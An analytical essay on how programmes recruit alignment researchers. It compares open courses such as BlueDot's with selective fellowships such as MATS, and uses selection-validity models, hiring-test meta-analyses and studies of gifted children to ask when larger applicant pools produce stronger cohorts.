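# Open funnels and selective screening in the search for alignment researchers

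## What are open funnels and selective screening, and how do people enter alignment research?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of it consists of experiments on language models. For instance, trainee researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, work on mechanistic interpretability (tracing the internal computations that produce a model's answer) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work a person cannot easily check).

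Few people do alignment research for a living. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches introductory courses on AI risk, estimates that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well, presumably counting policy people as well as researchers. Field-building is the work of increasing their number, skill and effectiveness. An open funnel is a route into the field with little or no selection at the start. Selective screening means choosing a small share of candidates before giving them costly training or mentoring. A programme can do both, because a field-builder can decide separately who may enter and who receives the costly training or mentoring.

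### Three choices

Programs that search for alignment researchers choose how many people may enter, how strictly to select them, at what age or career stage to do so, and how much to spend on each person chosen.

A program can take many more people when it offers reading material and a video call than when it offers a researcher's attention. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, an online course, puts about eight people in a group with one facilitator for five two-hour meetings, or an hour and a quarter of the facilitator's time per person. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, gives each fellow at least an hour a week with a mentor for ten to twelve weeks. For the round that starts in January 2027, each fellow also gets a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing time, and free housing and food. A cohort of 120 would cost about $5.2 million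 in stipends and computing alone.

Of the choices involved in selection, people in the field discuss timing least, perhaps because they have mostly settled it by default. A selector could test thirteen-year-olds or wait until somebody has published research. Alignment programmes select people later than their early teens. MATS takes nobody under 18, and most of its applicants have at least one degree.

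MATS also shows that a programme can be open at entry and strict later. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, any adult may apply, even without experience in AI safety. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort. An automated check for a bare minimum rejected only 212 of them, about one in ten, and a scoring round removed another 1,187. The remaining 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, who invited 519 to a work test or interview and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made 126 offers, about one for every seventeen applicants.

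MATS opens its application form, though, while BlueDot opens its teaching, so people who don't advance get very different things from the two programmes. An applicant whom MATS turns down has spent a few hours on written answers and a reasoning test, plus another three to five on a coding assessment if they got that far in the empirical track, and receives a letter, sometimes a long one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post that compares such letters, describes detailed feedback to a MATS candidate who reached the third stage. Someone who finishes a BlueDot course and goes no further has still been taught the material.

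BlueDot also selects people, but later and less visibly. During *Technical AI Safety*, a follow-on course, staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. BlueDot Impact's *Announcing Incubator Week v2* calls the two courses "feeders" for a selective week in which participants try to found new organisations. The group courses also involve some selection, since people apply for them, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes BlueDot in its collection of rejection letters. The step with no selection is a free starter course of about 90 minutes.

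### From introductory course to job

The usual route into alignment research runs from an introductory course to a part-time project, then a full-time fellowship, then a job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, sorts several dozen programmes by how ready an applicant should be, from hackathons and reading groups that anybody can join this week to competitive full-time fellowships. The author calls this sorting "somewhat vibes based", and one commenter objected to grouping light part-time programmes with a paid full-time one. But the order of the steps agrees with *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, which runs from courses and bootcamps through part-time, unpaid, online fellowships to more selective ones.

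BlueDot Impact says most people start with its AGI Strategy course, which is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Most of that time is spent reading and writing. People with a technical background can then take the 30-hour technical course, which assumes they already know roughly how developers train a language model. They can follow it with an optional project sprint, in which they try to make one small contribution under expert supervision.

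SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the current example of the part-time project. It pairs beginners with experienced mentors for three months of remote work, and in spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects. For many participants, this is the first time anyone in the field sees them do research rather than discuss it.

The full-time step is a fellowship such as the autumn 2026 round of MATS, which ran from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week on a research project with a mentor from a company such as Google DeepMind or from a non-profit. Those who do well can apply for a further six to twelve months of funding. In recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied received it, so the hardest selection happens before this stage.

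The last step is a job, though it nearly merges with the step before it at some employers, which run their own fellowships. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's four-month programme since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time. Four months of supervised research amounts to a long work trial, a test in which the candidate does a sample of the real work.

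People don't have to take these steps in order. MATS recommends SPAR and technical bootcamps to people who want to improve their chances of admission, but its fellows range from undergraduates to senior engineers changing careers. Anthropic asks for neither a doctorate nor published papers. MATS also encourages rejected applicants to reapply and reports that it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

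### How many apply and how many get in

BlueDot Impact (2025) reported that it had trained about 5,000 people. It now counts more than 10,000 alumni, and the current description of its AGI Strategy course puts the number trained at 12,000. If BlueDot's estimate of the field's size is roughly right, its alumni outnumber the whole workforce, so most of them must be doing something else. MATS, a selective program, had 631 alumni in August 2026.

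Demand for selective places has grown faster than the number of places. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for five successive cohorts, the last being summer 2026. (Seven people appear twice in the last figure, which is why the stage-by-stage count above starts from 2,203.) The fairest comparison is probably between summers. Applications rose by 52% from summer 2025 to summer 2026, while the cohort grew by 22%, from the 98 fellows recorded in MATS's *Summer 2025* to 120. MATS expected at least as many applicants again for autumn 2026. It has also begun to run three cohorts a year, which adds places without making any one cohort larger.

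It is hard to tell whether the new applicants differ from earlier ones. MATS interprets its figures as a slow shift towards people with fewer formal credentials, citing a growing share whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its own table shows that share falling from 44% to 35% over the five cohorts. The share with doctorates drops sharply in the latest cohort, from 28% to 8%, but about a quarter of that cohort's applicants fall into none of the listed levels of education, so missing answers may explain the drop.

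Admission rates below 3% are common at other fellowships. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week programme in London for about 25 people at a time, says that programmes like its own admit between 1% and 5% of applicants and that it admits around 3%. That would mean about 800 applicants per cohort. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, repeats a figure of about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, based on more than 2,000 applications. The part-time step admits a much larger share, around one applicant in five.

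These rates make the field look more closed than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. SPAR's *Advice for applying* has the clearest data. In autumn 2025, 13% of the people who applied to one or two SPAR projects got a place, against 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Mentors decide separately, so each application is another chance, although keener and better-prepared people may also send more of them. Applying to several fellowships improves the odds in the same way. A candidate with a 4% chance at each of six programmes would have about a 22% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. Because the programmes look for similar things, the true figure for an average applicant is lower, but still well above 4%.

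### Measuring selection

An admission rate, or selection ratio, is the share of candidates who get in. It measures how hard a programme is to enter, but not whether the right people enter it. Precision and recall measure that. Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be strong, and recall is the share of all strong people who are selected. Both depend on validity, the correlation between candidates' scores at selection and their later performance. A validity of 0 means the scores carry no information about later performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

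Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are strong, meaning they would do the best research if all 1,000 got the chance. The counts in the table are rounded and based on a validity of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, with scores and performance both following a bell curve.

| Admitted, out of 1,000 | Selection ratio | Strong people admitted | Strong people missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
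| 50, by lottery | 5% | 1 | 19 | 2% | 5% |
| 50, by score | 5% | 6 | 14 | 12% | 30% |
| 100, by score | 10% | 9 | 11 | 9% | 45% |
| 200, by score | 20% | 13 | 7 | 6.5% | 65% |

With 50 places, selecting by score finds six of the 20 strong people, six times as many as a lottery would on average. It misses the other 14 and fills 44 places with people who may still be good researchers. A programme's selection can therefore work even though it turns away most of the best applicants. Adding places raises recall and lowers precision. Going from 50 to 100 places adds three strong people, and going from 100 to 200 adds four more. Whether the extra places are worthwhile depends on the cost per place, which is very low for an online course and tens of thousands of dollars for a fellowship.

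Measuring validity is hard because a programme sees the later work only of the people it admitted. Those people all scored well, so their scores differ little and can explain little of the variation in their later work. This effect on the correlation, known as range restriction, can be large. In the example above, the correlation is 0.5 across all 1,000 candidates but about 0.2 among the 50 with the highest scores, so anyone who studied only the fellows would wrongly conclude that the test was nearly worthless.

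MATS (2026) found something similar in its own records. It measured how well its application score separated applicants whom mentors later ranked from those they didn't, using the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. A useless score would get 0.5. The figure was 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among applicants who had already reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, because the same score decided who reached the mentors. Both figures concern the mentors' choices, which come before any research.

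Recall in the table counts only strong people who applied. A gifted physics student who has never heard of alignment research is not among the 14 whom the programme missed, because she was not one of the 1,000 applicants. A better test would not find her, but wider recruitment might. Universal screening might too. It means testing everyone in a population, including people who neither applied nor were recommended.

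## When does a larger applicant pool yield better researchers?

A programme with a fixed number of places gains from extra applicants only if it can tell the strong ones from the weak ones. If it filled its places by lottery, 10,000 applicants would give it fellows no better on average than 1,000 would. Personnel psychologists have a simple model of this, based on the selection ratio, the validity of the screening, and a number that is harder to obtain, which is how the extra applicants compare with the people who would have applied anyway.

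### The standard model

Each applicant has a score, S, and an ability, A, which is how well they would do research if admitted. Suppose that both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that somebody at 1 is ahead of about 84% of applicants. If the correlation between S and A is r, the validity, then an applicant who scores s has an expected ability of r × s. With r = 0.3, an applicant who scores 2 has an expected ability of only 0.6, because a very high score on a weak test comes more from luck, or from skills that research doesn't need, than from ability.

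The programme admits everyone who scores above a cutoff c. Some of these people turn out better than the guess and some worse, but the errors cancel out across the group. So the mean ability of the people admitted is r times their mean score:

E[A | S > c] = r × E[S | S > c] = r × φ(c) / p

The left-hand side is the average ability of people who score above the cutoff c. On the right, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and p is the selection ratio.

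When a programme has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean score, and the people above it have a mean score of 1.75. If r, the correlation between score and ability, is 0.3, their mean ability is 0.53 standard deviations above the average applicant's. With 10,000 equally able applicants, the cutoff rises to 2.33, the mean score to 2.67 and the mean ability to 0.80. The larger pool helps, but a test with r = 0.5 would help more, raising the mean ability of those selected from the original 1,000 applicants to 0.88.

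Adding applicants also helps less as the pool grows. At r = 0.3, doubling the pool from 1,000 to 2,000 applicants adds 0.09 standard deviations, while doubling it from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 0.07 and takes five times as many new applicants.

These figures assume that validity stays the same as the pool grows, but it may fall. Reviewers with ten times as many applications have less time for each, and a programme may drop its interviews. If r fell from 0.3 to below 0.2, the programme would do worse with 10,000 applicants than with 1,000.

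The model goes back to H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell, who published tables for employers in 1939. An employer looked up the share of applicants who would be satisfactory, the selection ratio and the validity, and read off the precision, which is the share of hires who would be satisfactory. The tables showed that even a weak test is useful to an employer who can turn most applicants away, which is also the best argument for a large applicant pool.

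### When the extra applicants are weaker

The example above assumed that the 9,000 newcomers were as able, on average, as the first 1,000 applicants. Wider advertising may well bring in weaker applicants, since many people who know the field and feel ready for it have already applied. Suppose the newcomers average half a standard deviation lower in ability, with the same spread, and the test measures them just as well. The table gives the mean ability of the 100 people admitted, in standard deviations above the average of the first 1,000 applicants.

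| Applicants for 100 places | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| 9,000 more, equally able | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 9,000 more, weaker, one cutoff for all | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| 9,000 more, weaker, screen also uses source | 0.54 | 0.98 | 1.48 |

With one cutoff for everyone, the weaker newcomers make the admitted group worse at r = 0.3 (0.53 falls to 0.37) and better at r = 0.7 (1.23 rises to 1.46). The larger pool lets the programme set a higher cutoff, which raises the mean score of those admitted. But a newcomer is likely to be less able than an original applicant with the same score. A score is partly luck, so the best guess at anyone's ability lies between their score and their group's average, and the newcomers' average is lower. The expected gap in ability at equal scores is 0.5 × (1 − r²), which is 0.46 for the weak test (r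 = 0.3) and 0.26 for the strong one (r = 0.7).

At a screening validity of r = 0.3, the higher cutoff raises mean ability by 0.23 standard deviations. But newcomers take about 86 of the 100 places, and their lower average ability, a gap of 0.46, reduces the mean by 0.39. At r = 0.7, the higher cutoff adds 0.43 and the newcomers' lower average subtracts only 0.20. The two effects balance at a validity of about 0.46.

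A programme can avoid the loss by considering how each applicant heard about it, such as through a referral, a particular course or an online advertisement, and ranking people by expected ability rather than by score. This amounts to a higher cutoff for newcomers. Extra applicants can no longer lower the expected quality of the group, because the programme is free to ignore them. At r = 0.3, 88 or 89 of the 100 places go to the original applicants, and mean ability rises only from 0.53 to 0.54. The programme has then paid for wide recruitment but mostly chosen people it would have reached anyway. It also has to know how much weaker the newcomers are on average, and if it underestimates their ability, it will turn away good people because of how they heard about the programme.

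Still, most of the strong applicants are in the weaker group. If 20 of the first 1,000 applicants count as strong, about 48 of the 9,000 newcomers meet the same standard, or one in 190, compared with one in 50 among the first applicants. So advocates of open recruitment can be right that many strong people are outside the usual channels, but a programme with a poor test is still right to expect a worse cohort if it recruits there.

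### Heavy-tailed output

Standard deviations of ability may understate how much it matters which researchers are selected. In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of scientists who publish n papers falls in proportion to 1/n². For every 100 scientists with one paper, there would be about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up a large part of the total.

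Recent data support the skew in researchers' output more than they support Lotka's formula for it. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) compared several curves with researchers' total publication counts. The best fit was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. It stayed within one percentage point of the real cumulative distribution. A simple power law, the family that includes Lotka's law, was off by as much as 30 points, although a power law with its lower end cut off came within two. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) advises not worrying much about the type of curve, since data often can't settle it, and asking what share of output the top 1% or 10% produce.

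In Poland, the most productive 1% of scientists account for about 10% of the country's research output, and the top 10% account for about 50%. Kwiek and Roszka report these shares in *Top performers and top journals* (2026) and say they have hardly changed in three decades. The figures come from their earlier study, *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024), which followed individual scientists' publications from 1992 to 2021.

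The share depends heavily on whom one counts. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that, among physicists with long publishing careers, the top 1% wrote 4.0% of the papers and received about 7% of the citations. Their share of papers is only slightly higher than the 3.7% of output produced by the top 1% of workers in jobs such as cooking. The Polish figure is probably higher because it includes many people who published once or twice and stopped.

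Paper counts are a poor measure of the value of research, so Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used a survey instead. It asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, and from the answers they inferred how productive the professors believed themselves to be. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th, and within narrower fields the ratio was about 29. They estimate that allocating existing funding and time better could raise total output by about 160%, and they see large gains from new ways of identifying talent. They call these figures plausible upper bounds.

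The same survey can't separate a professor's ability from advantages gained during a career, such as a good laboratory or a famous employer. This matters when skewed output is used to argue for early selection. Sociologists of science have long held that early recognition brings resources, which bring further success. If so, a selective programme partly creates the differences in researchers that it later seems to have identified.

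When performance is heavy-tailed, employers have reason both to recruit widely and to select carefully. Each extra applicant has a small chance of being extraordinary, and missing such a person is a large loss. The difference between a good choice and an average one is also larger, so careful selection matters more. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends that employers in such fields spend heavily on advertising and selection, provided that performance is at least partly predictable.

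Suppose that output in the model is lognormal, with the top 1% of the first 1,000 applicants producing about 9% of the total and the top 10% producing 39%, a little less unequal than Polish science. At r = 0.3, the 100 people admitted from 1,000 would produce on average 1.6 times as much as the mean applicant. Adding 9,000 equally able newcomers would raise that figure to 2.1, while adding 9,000 weaker ones would lower it to 1.4. At r = 0.7, the weaker newcomers would raise it from 2.8 to 3.5. Weaker newcomers again start to help at a validity of about 0.46, so in this example heavy tails make the choice of pool more important but don't change which choice is right.

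### Can anyone identify the most productive people in advance?

It is roughly true of science that a few people produce most of the value. Some field-builders argue that a programme should therefore find those few and concentrate on them, but this doesn't follow, because nobody can pick them out at the start. In the lognormal example, the 100 most productive of the 1,000 applicants produce 39% of the output. The 100 with the highest scores produce 16% at r = 0.3 and 22% at r = 0.5, while 100 chosen by lottery would produce 10%.

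Results can be skewed even when nobody differs in ability. A lottery makes a few people very rich, though every ticket has the same chance of winning. 80,000 Hours adds that output can correlate with intelligence even if its extreme values are due to luck. Whether the predictable part of output is very unequal depends on how the causes combine. If research output is the product of several abilities, or depends on getting every one of many steps right, small advantages multiply, and a selector who can measure them will predict large differences in output. If the causes add together instead, the predictable differences will be modest.

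The best evidence Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd found comes from a 2016 study of 2,887 physicists by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues. In its model, a paper's citations equal a fixed personal factor for the scientist multiplied by luck, which is drawn afresh for each paper. Luck is distributed more unequally than the personal factor, with the luckiest 1% of papers having 8.7% of all the luck and the top 1% of scientists having 3.1% of the personal factor. Over a long career, luck averages out and the personal factor becomes the main reason some scientists end up with far more citations than others.

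So scientific success is partly predictable, but mainly from a record of scientific work. Sinatra's team could estimate the personal factor from a scientist's early papers, and it identified Nobel laureates better than paper counts, which did barely better than chance. But Daniel and Todd point out that a forecast from the first 20 papers was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the most prolific scientists. An estimate based on the first six years of publications also requires waiting another ten years for citations. A fellowship for people with one paper or none can't use these estimates. Daniel and Todd cite one much earlier signal, mathematics olympiad scores, but only for one discipline.

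The review made Daniel and Todd a little less confident that predicted performance is very unequal in general, although they still guess that it is for complex work whose output has no ceiling. One reader of their forum post argued that citations exaggerate differences in quality, because people cite the best-known paper even when the next one is nearly as good. Another asked whether a funder loses much by supporting the second-best researcher, since the best one will probably use that person's work anyway. In alignment, this objection seems strong when several groups are working on the same problem, but weaker when nobody else would have had the idea.

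A third commenter cited evidence that experts can sometimes recognize quality early. A Canadian advice service rated inventions, and many inventors went ahead despite poor ratings, so the outcomes are known for both well-rated and poorly rated inventions. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. According to another reader, the raters could tell the top 2% from the rest but could hardly separate the next 18%. The raters were judging actual inventions, though, so the result is more relevant to judging a research proposal or a work trial than a person's potential.

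### How well do hiring tests predict performance?

Whether a programme's validity is above or below 0.46 is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied most closely in ordinary employment. For two decades the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put general ability tests, work samples and structured interviews all above 0.5. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the true figures are considerably lower.

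Their argument concerns range restriction. Some validity studies test applicants and follow the ones who get the job, but about 80% test people who already work for the employer. In studies of applicants, selection can narrow the range of scores a great deal, and researchers rightly correct the correlation upwards. In studies of current employees, the narrowing is usually slight because the employer seldom used the test under study to hire them. Earlier reviewers had applied the large correction from applicant studies to both kinds.

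The table shows the old and new average validities from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fourth column gives a low estimate that validity should exceed in nine out of ten settings. The last column gives the model's result using the 2022 average, with 100 people chosen from 1,000.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low estimate | Mean ability of those admitted |
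|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 |

A structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale, is now the best single selection method on average. An ordinary conversation is less than half as good. But the validity of structured interviews ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so an employer who adopts them without care may gain very little.

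The estimate for ability tests has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look* (2024) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation with job performance of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, also found a steep decline over time. They attribute it to employers increasingly asking for degrees, which has made the applicants for a given job more alike in ability before anyone tests them.

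Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the lower figures. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, they argue that range restriction can be substantial among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only where an employer has hired very selectively on something close to the test itself, which they think is rare. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they also favour corrections wherever the necessary information exists. The debate continued with *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, in which Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defended the use of ability tests in both hiring and admissions. The new estimates look like the safer planning assumption, partly because practitioners told Sackett's team that they had never managed to reproduce the old ones.

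On those estimates, no single method reaches 0.46 on average. A programme that used only one method, with the same cutoff for everyone, would get a slightly or considerably worse cohort by recruiting from a group half a standard deviation weaker. But Sackett and colleagues calculate a validity of 0.61 for a combination of six methods: an ability test, a biographical questionnaire, a structured interview, and measures of conscientiousness, integrity and judgement in work situations. Without the ability test, the figure is still 0.56. With either combination, the same recruitment drive would produce a better cohort.

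The better selection methods are hard to use on a large applicant pool. Interviewers can't see 10,000 people, and work samples and knowledge tests suit only applicants who already have the skills. Ability tests are cheap and quick, so they tend to be the remaining option. They may also predict performance in alignment fellowships better than the table suggests. Fellowships are partly training, and older studies found that ability strongly predicts how well people learn, although Sackett and colleagues warn that nobody has yet rechecked those studies for the same statistical error. If ability tests have lost validity because applicants are now so similar, wider recruitment could also restore some of it by making the pool more varied.

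All these figures come from ordinary jobs and mostly concern overall job performance, which is very different from original research. Alignment programmes need their own measurements, and the validity figures MATS has published so far concern its mentors' choices.

### The cost of a larger pool

In 1949 Hubert Brogden showed that if testing costs nothing, the benefit from selection is proportional to the test's validity. A programme that selects with a validity of 0.3 therefore gets 30% of the benefit that a perfect test would bring. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, use this result to argue against squaring correlations, a habit that often leads people to dismiss a validity of 0.3 because it "explains" only 9% of the variation in performance.

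Testing does cost something, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later built the cost into a general theory of selection decisions. In its usual form, the net benefit is

n × r × z × V − N × C

where n is the number of people admitted, z is their mean score, V is the value of one standard deviation of performance, N is the number of applicants and C is the cost of assessing each one. The second term grows in step with the number of applicants, while z grows more and more slowly, so there is always a point at which further recruitment stops paying.

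Employers usually count only their own costs in C, but applicants' time is the larger item. Suppose an application takes five hours, which is plausible given what MATS asks for, and a reviewer spends half an hour on it. Then 9,000 extra applicants spend 45,000 hours applying, and reviewers spend 4,500 hours on their applications. For each of the 100 places, that is 45 hours of the programme's time and 450 hours of applicants' time, which is more than the 400 hours in a ten-week fellowship at 40 hours a week.

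At r = 0.3 and with equally able newcomers, the larger pool raises a fellow's output from 1.6 to 2.1 times that of a typical applicant. If the hours people spend on applications could otherwise have gone into research at the typical applicant's level, each fellow would need about six months of full-time work to make up for them. The larger pool is therefore well worth the time if the advantage lasts for a career, but not if the fellow leaves the field after ten weeks. If the newcomers are weaker and the programme uses one cutoff, the larger pool brings no gain to offset the hours spent.

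The assumption about applicants' time is probably too harsh, since many would not have spent those hours on research, and some learn from a work test or reuse their answers elsewhere. But the programme bears only a tenth of the cost in this example. If it considers only its own budget, it will keep advertising after extra applications stop being worthwhile for the field. Automated review makes this worse because it cuts the programme's share further without reducing the applicants' five hours. A short first stage that rejects most people would save time for both applicants and the programme.

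## How well does childhood ability predict scientific achievement?

Hiring tests measure adults who have already chosen a kind of work. If a test could identify future scientists at 12 or 13, somebody could start teaching and recruiting them ten years earlier. Psychologists have followed gifted children into middle age, so there is direct evidence of how well such tests predict scientific achievement.

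### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971. He gave the SAT, a college entrance exam, to children four or five years younger than the students it was written for. The most able children score near full marks on ordinary school tests, but the SAT is hard enough to show differences between them. Few of the children had studied algebra, so the mathematics section probably tested their reasoning more than their schooling.

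Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* describes four cohorts of children and one of graduate students, with follow-ups planned up to age 65. Almost all of the children had already scored in the top 3% on a school achievement test.

| Identified | People | Age | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 2,188 | 12–13 | SAT mathematics 390 or verbal 370 (top 1 in 100) |
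| 1976–1979 | 778 | 12 | Mathematics 500 or verbal 430 (top 1 in 200) |
| 1980–1983 | 501 | 12 | Mathematics 700 or verbal 630 (top 1 in 10,000) |
| 1992–1997 | 1,130 | 12–14 | Top 3% on part of a school achievement test |
| 1992 | 714 | 23–25 | First or second year of a doctorate in a top American science, mathematics or engineering department |

About four decades after the first tests, *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reported on 1,650 people from the two oldest cohorts, all in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at 13. Makel and colleagues published a similar count in 2016 for two groups in the top 1 in 10,000, one from SMPY and one from a talent search at Duke University. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reproduces those results.

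| Outcome | US population | Top 1 in 100, SMPY | Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (including law and medicine) | just under 2% | 33% | 44% | 37% |
| Patent | 1% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in science and technology | 25% | 24% | 39% |
| Tenure at a research university | – | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |

A two-hour test at age 13 identified children who later earned doctorates at about 16 times the national rate and patents at eight times, which is impressive for a forecast over several decades.

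Raising the cutoff from the top 1% to the top 0.01% adds less than one might expect. The Duke group's rates of patents and tenure are hardly above those of the top 1%, and the more select SMPY group was no more likely to have published. The SMPY group's members were younger when researchers counted their achievements, so some of the difference may still appear. In the 20-year follow-ups, which allow a fairer comparison, 30% of those who had scored at least 500 on either section had doctorates, compared with 50% of those who had scored at least 700.

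Differences in ability within the top 1% predict later achievement. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 people from the top 1% into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. Over 25 years later, the top quarter was well ahead of the bottom quarter in doctorates, publications, patents and high incomes. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow had found much the same in 2005. The pattern also held in a later analysis that controlled for people's level of education and the standing of their university, which counts against the idea that a high score helps only by getting people into good colleges. Lubinski and Benbow blame tests with low ceilings for the claim, often made by earlier writers, that ability stops mattering above some threshold. More than a third of the whole range of ability is inside the top 1%, and ordinary tests don't measure differences within it.

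Stanley's test also left out spatial ability, which includes imagining how shapes fit together. His team tested 563 of the children for it in the late 1970s. By the age of 48, 160 of them had a publication or a patent. Their SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variation in which kind of work they had produced (humanities and social science, biology and medicine, physical science and technology, or a patent alone), and the spatial tests explained another 7.5%. Those with publications in science and technology tended to be strong in mathematical, verbal and spatial ability, so a screen that tests only the first two will miss some future scientists and engineers.

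### What the study leaves open

SMPY has no comparison group of equally able children who were never tested. Stanley set out to help the children as well as study them, and many could take summer courses that covered a year of school chemistry or mathematics in three weeks. Their later success may be partly due to that help, or to learning at 12 that they were exceptional. Comparing them with national base rates also tends to exaggerate how well ability predicts achievement, because the first cohort came mostly from Maryland, and heavily from the Baltimore area, where a child interested in mathematics had a major research university nearby. A fair comparison would be with other children from the same families and schools.

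These doubts apply less to comparisons within the study, because everyone compared took the test. High scorers may still have received more attention than low scorers. But *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of this research, notes that the findings about the top 1% also appear in random samples, where no talent search had intervened. Childhood ability therefore probably does predict scientific achievement, even if the published multiples of the base rate are too high.

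The study also can't directly measure how many future scientists it missed, because it didn't follow the children who scored below the cutoff, but base rates allow an estimate. If 33% of the top 1% earn doctorates and 2% of everybody does, the top 1% will supply about one in six doctorates. They will also supply about 8% of patent holders. The top 1 in 10,000 will supply about 0.2% of doctorates.

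### Terman's missing laureates

The best-known failure of early testing began in 1921, half a century before SMPY, when the American psychologist Lewis Terman started selecting children with IQs in the top 1%. He followed 1,528 of them for decades, and none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley, who shared the prize for the transistor, and the physicist Luis Alvarez both won after Terman had tested and rejected them as boys. Shockley had scored 129, roughly the top 3%.

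*Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) attributes Terman's failure to select a future laureate to how rare laureates are and how high he set his cutoff. People often cite the failure as proof that IQ tests can't find great scientists, but a rough calculation supports the paper's explanation. Suppose that one child in a million would go on to win a science Nobel, and that all of those children were in the top 1% by IQ. A group of 1,528 from the top 1% would then have about one chance in seven of including a laureate, so Terman should have expected none even with a perfect test.

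The rejections of Shockley and Alvarez are slightly more informative, since they concern recall, the share of future laureates that a test identifies. A test that identifies 80% of them would miss both of two candidates only 4% of the time, so Terman's cutoff was probably not that good. A test that identifies half would miss both 25% of the time, so two misses would not be very surprising. The two men are also not a random sample, since the story is famous because both were missed. In response, Stanley tested mathematical reasoning instead of general intelligence. He suspected, though nobody can check, that this would have identified both men.

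### Are the best children and the best adults the same people?

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) argue much more broadly against early selection in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. Their review in *Science* draws on 19 datasets with 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and opera composers. Their main finding is that the best young performers and the best adults are "nearly 90%" different people.

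The largest body of evidence comes from sport. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as seniors. Of those who competed internationally as seniors, 72% had not done so as juniors. In the terms used for selection, choosing junior internationals would have a precision of 18% and a recall of 28%. Güllich and colleagues combine the two into one figure:

overlap = P / (1 + P × (1 − R) / R)

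P is the precision and R is the recall. The formula gives the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them. These rounded inputs give 12%, and the review reports 13%, which is why the groups are described as "nearly 90%" different. The figure is always lower than both precision and recall, so it makes an early predictor look worse than either does.

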